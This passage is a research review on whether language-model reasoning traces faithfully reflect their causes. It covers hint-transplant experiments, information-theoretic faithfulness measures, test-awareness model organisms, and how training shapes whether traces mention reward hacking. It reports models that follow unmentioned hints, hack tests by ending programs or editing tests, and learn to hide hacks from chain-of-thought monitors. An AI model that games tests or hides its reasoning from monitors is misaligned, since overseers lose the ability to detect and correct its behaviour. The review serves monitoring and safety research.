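Macar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer each exam question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the model chose that option at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace after every sentence, added each partial trace to the question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations of each.

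The model that wrote the continuations never saw the hint, so any shift towards the hinted answer had to come through the transplanted text. In a hypothetical example from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a blog post on the experiment, the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time with the first eight of 30 sentences transplanted, so those eight sentences add 20 percentage points.

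In most of the 40 traces, the share of hinted answers rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. DeepSeek models usually begin a correction with "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The words in these traces influence even a model that has never seen the hint. The traces also leave out the professor's opinion, which helped determine what the model wrote. Each sentence may still be reasonable. In the blog post's example, a sentence that supports one answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. The hint biases which considerations come up and which ones the model goes back to question, as with the dismissive remark about the server agent's backups.

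A reader who checks such a trace line by line may find nothing wrong. In informal tests, the researchers asked other models to find the flaw in hinted traces. Weaker models never found it. Frontier models often agreed with the faulty reasoning, even though they could easily answer the same question on their own. A simple word-counting classifier told hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65–75% accuracy, better than chance, partly because words of doubt were rarer in the hinted traces.

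The blog post also suggests that the hint goes unmentioned because training rewards a trace for helping the model reach a correct answer, and repeating a hint already in the prompt usually doesn't help. The hint does appear when mentioning it is useful, as in "Wait, the professor suggested answer B, perhaps I should reconsider".

### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

Macar and colleagues call this process *nudged reasoning*, in which the model really is working towards an answer but the hint biases many small choices along the way. The rival account, post-hoc rationalisation, is that the model settles on the hinted answer at the start and then writes a case for it. Macar and colleagues prefer the first account because the hint's effect builds up gradually and because hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

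Neither argument is conclusive. If the model had chosen option B before writing and then argued for it point by point, a model without the hint would also become more likely to choose B as it read more of the argument. The transplant measures how the text affects a model that reads it, which is compatible with either account of the model that wrote it. The high failure rate shows that the hint often has only a weak effect, but all 40 traces come from runs in which the model chose the hinted answer.

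It is more informative to keep the hint in the original prompt and force the model to answer at different points in its reasoning. Its confidence in the hinted answer should be high from the first sentence if it is rationalising, and should climb as it reasons if the reasoning is nudging it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that confidence climbed in two distilled models closely related to the one in the transplant experiment, and stayed mostly flat in reasoning models. Nudging therefore describes the distilled models better, while rationalisation is probably the better description of the reasoning models on these questions. The conclusion about distilled models is still open to doubt, because they answer so poorly before reasoning that a forced answer could miss a preference they already have.

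Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant with the same 14-billion-parameter model and two kinds of misleading cue: a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. They used 20 silent traces for each. The chance of the wrong answer reached 50% at 35% of the way through the trace after a fabricated claim, and at 72% after a bare assertion.

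They point out that they didn't transplant traces from runs without a cue, and Macar and colleagues describe no such control either. Any trace that ends in option B will probably make a model more likely to choose B as it reads more of the trace, whatever caused the trace to be written. A fair comparison would use traces from runs without a cue that reached the same wrong answer. A trace that doesn't mention the cue may also name the option, so stating an answer could cause part of the late rise after bare assertions.

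The same experiments compare an answer with a reason when both are in the prompt. All three models adopted the wrong option more often after the bare assertion:

| Model | After a fabricated claim | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

This resembles the file task, in which a plan mattered more than the facts behind it. But mere repetition of the option can't explain the result, because the assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the option by 71 points when it came from an authority and by only 4 when it came from the patient.

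### Splitting the effect of a hint

Zaman and Srivastava put numbers on the two ways in which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c a trace written without the hint, and c_h a trace written with it but silent about it. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in p from adding the hint to the question while keeping the ordinary trace. The indirect effect is the change in p from keeping the plain question but replacing the ordinary trace with the one the hint produced, so measuring it means transplanting a whole trace. Suppose p is 10% with the plain question and ordinary trace, 30% when only the hint is added, and 40% when only the trace is replaced. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

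With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger when metadata contained the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explicit answer key encourages the model to take the answer and justify it, while a subtle mark influences the answer through the reasoning.

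In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect. Traces written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely after the hint was removed, so whatever pushed the model towards that answer did not act through the trace.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hints reveal only the causes that an experimenter thought to plant. To find measures that apply to any task, Jia and colleagues study how information flows from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A. Besides sufficiency and necessity, they define *completeness*, which means that anyone who has read the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt.

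- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, here the amount by which the prompt reduces the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

They estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to another model and computing its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties, they prevent the answer tokens from attending to part of the context and measure how far the answer's distribution moves:

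completeness gap = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ]

necessity score = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ]

A small completeness gap means the answer hardly changes when the model can't read the prompt directly. A large necessity score means the answer changes a lot when the model can't read the trace. As an alternative, the paper calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token, and compares the prompt tokens' share of that sensitivity with the trace tokens' share.

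Necessity is the same property as influence. Completeness covers only part of accuracy. It rules out causes that bypass the trace, but in a nudged trace, a hint could have its whole effect through the choice of arguments without being mentioned. That trace would be complete but would still mislead readers about why the model gave its answer. Sufficiency establishes neither influence nor accuracy.

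Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, which isn't quite right. By definition,

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

and entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information can never exceed H(A | C). A fully sufficient trace is therefore always complete. If every trace ends by stating the action the agent then takes, the traces are complete as well as sufficient, however poor their reasons are. The estimated scores can still disagree, because they come from different models and from blocked attention.

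To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged following the hint in 89.4% of cases and the distilled model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures. It scored lower than the distilled model on the necessity score from blocked attention, and Jia and colleagues conclude that this score is unreliable.

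The "wrong" necessity score may have been right, because acknowledging a hint makes a trace more accurate but doesn't show how much the trace influences the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to disclose cues more often than distilled models but depend less on their traces, which is the pattern this score shows. Comparing two models is also a weak test, since a meaningless measure would rank them correctly half the time. The sensitivity measure adds up over tokens, so a longer trace may score higher on necessity just because it is longer.

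The completeness gap is hard to interpret when a model is almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair code, the gap varied erratically with the model's certainty, so a large gap didn't reliably indicate that the model had bypassed the trace.

### A planted behaviour that reveals a belief

Researchers can also track a cause by giving it a visible effect. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron on documents stating that code evaluators like type hints while ordinary users prefer simple code. The model then added type hints more often when it took a task to be a test. Because the original model used them about equally often in both settings, any extra type hints show that the trained model has recognised a test, whatever its trace contains.

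A later experiment with this model used the excess to distinguish three routes by which the test could affect the code. On the stated route, the trace mentions the test. On the unstated route, the trace doesn't mention the test but still leads the model to add type hints, perhaps through remarks about professional standards. On the direct route, the model's recognition of the test affects the code without going through the trace.

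When it wrote a reasoning trace, the model used type hints about 70% of the time if the prompt indicated a test and 12% if it indicated ordinary use. The entire increase occurred in responses whose traces mentioned the test. With instructions not to reason, the model used type hints in about 25% of tests. The experimenter also regenerated traces that mentioned a test, up to 20 times each, until they no longer did. Type hints still appeared in about half of those cases, for an overall rate of roughly 40%.

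| How the model worked | Type hints in tests | Stated route | Unstated route | Direct route | Ordinary habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own trace | 70% | 60 points | none | none | 10 points |
| Mentions of the test resampled away | 40% | none | 15 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| Without a trace | 25% | none | none | 15 points | 10 points |

The estimate in the middle row assumes that the direct route is as strong with a trace as without one, because the experiment measured that route only in runs without a trace. The 15 points for the unstated route are the remainder. The effect also depended on the wording of the test announcement, and most other wordings produced far fewer type hints.

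The unstated route may include a mention effect. A trace with no reference to a test could still include "I will add type hints", and the estimate doesn't separate the effect of that plan from the effect of remarks about good practice. Removing such plans from the resampled traces would show how much of the 15 points depends on them.

Montoya and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of their type-hint models, using tasks other than coding. The probes could still tell test prompts from ordinary ones after resampling had removed the mentions of a test, with AUROCs of 0.81 in one model and 0.71 in the other. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a neutral marker instead of type hints. The model writes the marker in its visible response when it recognises a test, but never writes that it is being tested.

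### What each test can establish

Even two tests of influence can give different figures for the same step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each intermediate name. They changed one name, either by editing the text or by patching the hidden states at that name, and predicted the new answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches.

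They recommend treating results from text edits as an upper bound on influence. This advice is too general, because a text edit can also understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning, as Kang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may also come from a weakness of patching, which succeeded only 83% of the time even when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt.

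Jia and Mu also distinguish whether a model needs a trace from whether the trace constrains it. Cutting a trace short tests whether the model needs the missing text, and adding an error tests whether the text constrains what comes next.

In the table below, a positive result means that the test detected influence or that the trace passed an accuracy test, unless the entry gives another meaning.

| Test | Bears on | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
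|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short, or replace it with dots, and demand an answer | Influence | The model needed the missing text | The model could answer without it, but might still follow altered text |
| Alter a step or add an error | Influence | The text constrains what follows | The model ignored or corrected the edit, but may use the step in ordinary runs |
| Swap whole traces between prompts | Influence | The trace can outweigh the prompt, through its facts, its plan or both | The prompt dominates, or both traces favour the same action |
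| Insert an action statement, with a neutral sentence as control | Influence | Naming the action, together with any endorsement, makes it more likely | The statement had no effect there, perhaps because the model was already nearly certain |
| Change only the stated reasons | Influence | The action depends on those statements | The plan or the prompt outweighs them, though the reasons may have shaped the plan |
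| Resample from a sentence | Influence | Writing this sentence instead of another changes the outcome | The sentence matters little, or the model almost always writes it |
| Force answers at successive prefixes | Influence | The preference changed as the text grew | The preference was stable, though other text might have changed it |
| Probe the hidden state before the trace | Neither alone | The state contains information that predicts the action | This probe found no such information |
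| Steer or patch hidden states | Influence, if the change affects only trace tokens | The changed states affect the action | The states don't matter, or the method failed |
| Plant a hint in the prompt and look for it in the trace | Accuracy | The trace reports this cause, but may omit others | The trace omits a real cause, but may still be influential |
| Compare each factor's effect with how often explanations cite it | Accuracy | Explanations tend to cite the factors that matter more | Explanations omit or overstate factors in the prompt |
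| Have readers predict the model's answers to other cases | Accuracy, indirectly | The explanation is informative, though another model's might be too | The explanation is uninformative or misleading |
| Unlearn a step and ask again without a trace | Accuracy, in part | The model draws on what the step states | The model doesn't rely on it, or the unlearning was too weak |
| Track confidence in a cued answer | Both | If confidence climbs in a silent trace, the trace is influential and incomplete | If confidence is high throughout, the cue probably acted before the trace did |
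| Transplant a silent trace to a prompt without the hint | Both | The trace carries the hint's effect without naming it | The hint acts directly, or only together with the trace |
| Measure sufficiency | Neither alone | A reader can infer the answer from the trace | The trace leaves the answer open |
| Measure completeness | Accuracy, in part | Little of the prompt's effect bypasses the trace | Some of it probably does |
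| Measure necessity | Influence | The answer depends on the trace | The prompt alone would give much the same answer |
| Plant a behaviour that reveals a belief | Both | If the behaviour persists without the statement, the belief acts by another route | If it disappears, the statement, or text that came with it, was probably needed |

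## How training strengthens or breaks the link between mention and action

The tests described so far take a trained model as they find it. Training can change how often a model's traces name an action, how often the model takes that action, and how closely the two go together. If m is the share of traces that name action A, then

P(A) = m · a₁ + (1 − m) · a₀

where a₁ is the rate of the action among traces that name it and a₀ is the rate among the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent mentions cheating in 60% of its traces, and that it cheats in 70% of those runs and 10% of the others. It then cheats 46% of the time overall. Training that cut the mentions to 5% and left the other two rates alone would bring cheating down to 13%. But if the same training raised the rate among silent traces to 45%, the agent would cheat as often as before and almost never mention it.

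Most of the evidence concerns *reward hacking*, or scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI reasoning model, while being trained to write code that passed a set of tests, learned to end the program before all the tests had run. Reward hacking suits the question because researchers can often detect the act without reading the trace, and the trace often names it. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the instances of two widespread hacks, while one that also read the traces caught 95%.

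### Training on mentions without the act

A model can learn to hack from examples that contain no hacks. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, refer to such a case, which three of them had produced earlier with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They used short programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass them all is to treat that test's input as a special case. The experiment had four steps:

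1. The model wrote its reasoning and a solution under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the solution. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model did the sorting, and they then checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. They removed the prompt that encouraged hacking and trained the model on these examples.
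4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked more than before training. As a control, the researchers trained on honest answers with the encouraging prompt left in place, and hacking fell. They also report that the honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. This is less alarming because the ordinary training kept the encouraging prompt, and a model trained that way may learn to hack only when told to.

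In half of the traces that came with honest answers, the model mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one trace, where the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, the model mentioned a hack as an option, writing "I could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It then decided to implement the correct logic first, and did. In another, the model wrote that the function had to handle special cases to pass the tests, but it didn't carry out that plan and its code was honest. Most traces were less suspicious than these two. The researchers drew ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

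Training on these examples raised hacking in GPT-4o-mini, even though they always pair a mention of hacking with an honest answer. That pairing should teach the model to think of the hack without doing it, which would lower a₁, but m presumably rose by more. GPT-4o-mini seldom hacked without encouragement, and the training made it think about the tests far more than the neutral prompt would have. The results for other models fit this explanation. The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. When a model already considers hacking, the mentions have less room to raise m, and the honest answers have more effect on a₁.

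### Whether the words carry the effect

Features of the traces that no reader would notice might instead pass on a tendency to hack. This would be *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even when the text has no apparent connection with the trait. Every model tested hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's examples with the encouraging prompt removed than with it left in. Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain all of this, because it works best when the two models share the same starting point. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

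That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the mentions either. The control training puts honest answers after an instruction to hack, which teaches a model to ignore the instruction. Some of the gap could come from the control lowering hacking rather than the mentions raising it. It would help to train on the answers without their traces, and on traces that never refer to the tests. If hacking rose only when the traces discussed the tests, those mentions would be the most likely cause.

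If a model mentions special-casing more often after training and also hacks more often, there are two possible explanations. The mentions might lead the model to hack, which would be a mention effect at the moment of acting. Or training might have made hacking more likely directly, with the extra mentions as a by-product. Resampling the trained model's traces until they no longer refer to the tests would distinguish the two, since hacking should fall only if the mentions contribute to it.

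Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure. They generated answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour and trained on them under a more permissive one, which reduced hacking, deception and flattery in their experiments. The result confirms that the contrast between the two prompts matters, but it fits both explanations above equally well, because answers written under a discouraging prompt probably differ from other answers both in what they mention and in subtler ways.

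### Documents that discuss hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, came closer to separating the effect of words from the effect of what they assert. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set describes Claude as often hacking its rewards, and the other describes it as never doing so. Neither set contains an example of a hack, and both use terms related to hacking about equally often. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing the most persuasive review possible of a phone with known faults. A language model judged whether each response was a hack and whether the reasoning before it aimed at maximising reward.

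| Model and training | Responses with a hack | Reasoning that aims at reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, before | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest model, "Claude hacks" | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest model, "Claude never hacks" | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, before | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku, "Claude hacks" | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku, "Claude never hacks" | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Hacking moved in the direction that the documents described. If exposure to the vocabulary of hacking alone caused hacking, both sets should have raised it. There were exceptions among the smaller models, as one did not hack more after the first set, and another, which struggled to stay on task at all, did not hack less after the second.

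After training on the second set, the largest model wrote about maximising reward more than four times as often as before, yet it hacked about a quarter less. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra talk to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. So training can make a model mention reward more and hack less if the model learns to associate reward with harmless behaviour. But maximising reward is a motive rather than a specific action, so the result may not hold for a trace that names a particular hack.

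The effects weakened considerably after more realistic training. The rarest and worst behaviour, in which a model overwrote the test that graded it, fell back to zero or close to it.

### Penalising the mention

A developer who reads "let me skip these tests" in a trace may want to train the model not to write such things. Baker and colleagues give a reason to think this would help. They argue that after a sentence like that, a hack is a more natural continuation than an honest repair. Their argument combines the effect of the mention with the effect of the reasons around it. If this fully explained the link between the sentence and the hack, a model that stopped writing the sentence would also hack less.

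They tested this on an agent smaller than OpenAI's best models of the time. The agent had to repair small programs until they passed all their tests, and it could edit the tests, though the prompt told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the tests the agent left in place but failed the original ones. When the reward depended only on passing, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It wrote about the cheating openly enough that, halfway through training, GPT-4o could identify nearly all of it from the trace. In a second training run, the agent received the reward only if the program passed the tests and GPT-4o found no sign of cheating in the trace.

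The second agent cheated less than the first and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and GPT-4o now caught almost none of this cheating. In a typical trace, the agent considers a few fixes, says which files it will look at, and then edits a test so it always passes.

A hypothetical example shows why this can happen. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests with a clean trace and 0 otherwise, and an honest attempt passes 20% of the time.

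| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 20% | 0.2 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 100% | 0 |
| Cheats silently, when the hack is simple | 100% | 1 |
| Cheats silently, when the hack needs written working | 10% | 0.1 |

Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward behavior more common. The penalty removes the reward for open cheating, but for a simple hack, silent cheating still earns five times as much reward as honesty. The penalty therefore reduces cheating only when the agent can't cheat without writing about it, as in the last row, or hasn't yet discovered how to cheat silently. The second condition may explain why the penalty reduced cheating somewhat early in training, before silent cheating took over. The partial fall in cheating is also poor evidence for a mention effect, because the penalty would have made honest work relatively more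 rewarding even if the words had no influence.

Editing a test takes little thought, but Baker and colleagues expect more complicated hacks to be harder to hide, since the agent may have to reason about them explicitly. They also expect this protection to weaken as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports changes in that direction. Models that are better at predicting text, and some newer designs, can solve more problems without a written trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give a model more control over what it writes in the trace. Solving problems without a trace and controlling what the trace says both make it easier for a model to learn to hack without mentioning it.

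### Penalties that reach the trace by accident

Google observed a similar change in a training run not designed as an experiment. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and was not used for any released model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the traces, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

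The 61% overstates how much of the hacking became silent. If hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in vocabulary must have come from traces that mentioned hacking more briefly, or mentioned it and led to no hack.

In a comparable run where the reward was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show whether the penalty also affected how much the model hacked, since hacking often grows during training without any penalty on the trace, as it did in the first of Baker and colleagues' agents.

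Anthropic has had accidents similar to Google's. Redwood Research notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that about 8% of the traces in Claude Mythos's training were visible to the reward by mistake, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure is less serious than a deliberate penalty because the reward may still depend mostly on other things. OpenAI advises developers against putting strong pressure of any kind on the traces of their most capable models.

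Hiding the trace from the reward doesn't remove the pressure entirely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways in which a penalty on the visible output alone can clean up the reasoning:

- The same network writes both, so a model that learns to make its output look safe may start to do the same in its trace.
- A safe-looking trace makes a safe output more likely. Training that rewards the output therefore also reinforces the trace that led to it.

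The second of these depends on mentions influencing actions. If naming a hack makes the model more likely to carry it out, traces that don't name it will end in the hack less often and so be penalised less. Penalising only the hack would therefore gradually make mentions rarer too. The drop in mentions would partly reflect a real change in behaviour, because the model would be hacking less as well as writing about it less.

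The first can stop a model from mentioning an action without making it less likely to take it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a puzzle that couldn't be solved honestly because the researchers had shifted its target answer by a random amount. A model could succeed only by reading the answer from the checking program or by altering that program. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning this in its visible explanation, and mentions became rarer in the reasoning trace too. Any model that solved the puzzle must still have used one of these methods, even if its trace mentioned neither.

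### A penalty on changing too much

Developers often add a term to the reward that has nothing to do with hacking. It keeps the model's text close to what the model would have written before this stage of training:

objective = reward − β · D_KL( model in training ‖ original model )

This is a *KL penalty*, meant to stop a model from drifting into strange or unreadable text. D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the penalty's strength.

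In preliminary experiments from June 2026, researchers trained the open-weight model Olmo-3-32b on programming problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. The model learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. Its traces mostly discussed the cheating when it was trained without the penalty, but often didn't when it was trained with it, and this difference appeared in all three repetitions. In Qwen-2.5-32b, the traces didn't match the actions in many runs without the penalty and in nearly all runs with it.

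The researchers suggest that the model can find these hacks without reasoning, so a trace that describes the hack gets no more reward than one that doesn't. Because the reward doesn't favor either wording, even a weak KL penalty (only 2–3% of the total signal in these runs) can move the trace back towards what the original model would have written, which is an ordinary attempt at the problem. The penalty also affects the code, but there the reward for passing the tests outweighs it. Applying the penalty to the code alone roughly halved the disagreement between trace and action but did not end it, so the penalty's effect on the trace can't be the only cause.

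The prompt described these three fixed hacks in advance, and a language model judged whether each trace discussed them. A model might well need a written trace to discover a hack itself. But the same researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could come up with the known exploits in several test environments almost every time without reasoning.

The result shows that a model can learn to take an action without naming it, but not that naming it would have no influence. The models that openly discussed their hacks also misbehaved more on other tests than the ones that hacked in silence, which suggests that the wording of the traces affects what a model learns in training. That resembles the result with GPT-4o-mini, where training on traces about passing the tests increased hacking even though the answers were honest. A developer may then have to choose between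 a model that hides its hacks and one that admits them but generalises from them more widely.

### Rewarding the mention

Training can also make models mention cues more often. Hint tests had shown that models follow cues in the prompt without saying so. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin and colleagues (2025) addressed this with *verbalization fine-tuning*, which trains a model before reinforcement learning to acknowledge when a cue, such as a professor's opinion, has influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing wrong answers that new kinds of cue pointed to. For comparison, they gave the same reinforcement learning to a model with no preparation and to one that had first been trained against bias.

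They report how many responses were undetected hacks, and how often the models acknowledged the cue. These two figures imply how often the models hacked, provided that the second is a share of the responses in which the cue had an influence:

undetected hacks = hack rate × (1 − mention rate)

| Preparation | Undetected hacks | Cue acknowledged | Implied hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 6% | 94% | about 100% |
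| None | 88% | 11% | about 99% |
| Treatment against bias | 99% | 1% | about 100% |

By this calculation, the method changed how often the model said it was hacking but hardly changed how often it hacked. The first row is the least certain, because rounding alone would allow a true hack rate as low as 85%. The method helps with detection, since a monitor that reads the traces can now find almost all the hacks, but "only 6% undetected hacks" is easy to misread as meaning that the model has nearly stopped hacking.

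The three models differ widely in how often they mention the cue, yet all of them follow it nearly every time, so frequent hacking doesn't require frequent mentions. But we can't tell from these figures whether a mention makes a hack more likely, because a model that hacks 99% of the time without mentioning it can hardly hack more often. The reinforcement also rewarded hacking directly, which could have outweighed a considerable effect of mentioning. Acknowledgements rose from 8% to 42% after fine-tuning and reached 94% only after reinforcement, though the reward didn't require them. A better test would compare hack rates at the 42% stage, before reinforcement had pushed them close to 100%.

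Reinforcement learning can unintentionally strengthen a mention because it credits every part of a successful response, including parts that contributed nothing. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* illustrates this with a model that learns to approve or deny loans by a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. If traces that use a certain phrase happen to precede rewarded decisions early on, training may keep the phrase after it has stopped serving any purpose. The phrase would then predict the decision very well, but deleting it would not change the decision. So when training strengthens the link between mention and action, the trace may have become a better predictor of the action without gaining any influence over it.

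In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's trace and its output. This stage needs neither a monitor nor labels of good and bad behaviour. They tested it on three models whose traces had become less revealing through compression, training against a monitor and training on artificial documents. The traces of all three were easier to monitor afterwards. In models with undamaged traces, the trace also became more relevant to the final answer.

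As with the sufficiency measure, a trace can earn this reward just by stating the action, however poor its reasons. That may be enough for a monitor looking for hacks. In a related experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full marks, with a monitor that penalised signs of this trick in the trace. The model learned to write convincing mathematics and then give a negative number. When they added a reward based on mutual information, the model hid the trick less and used it less. With both rewards, the model loses the monitor's reward if its trace reveals the trick and the mutual-information reward if its trace conceals it.
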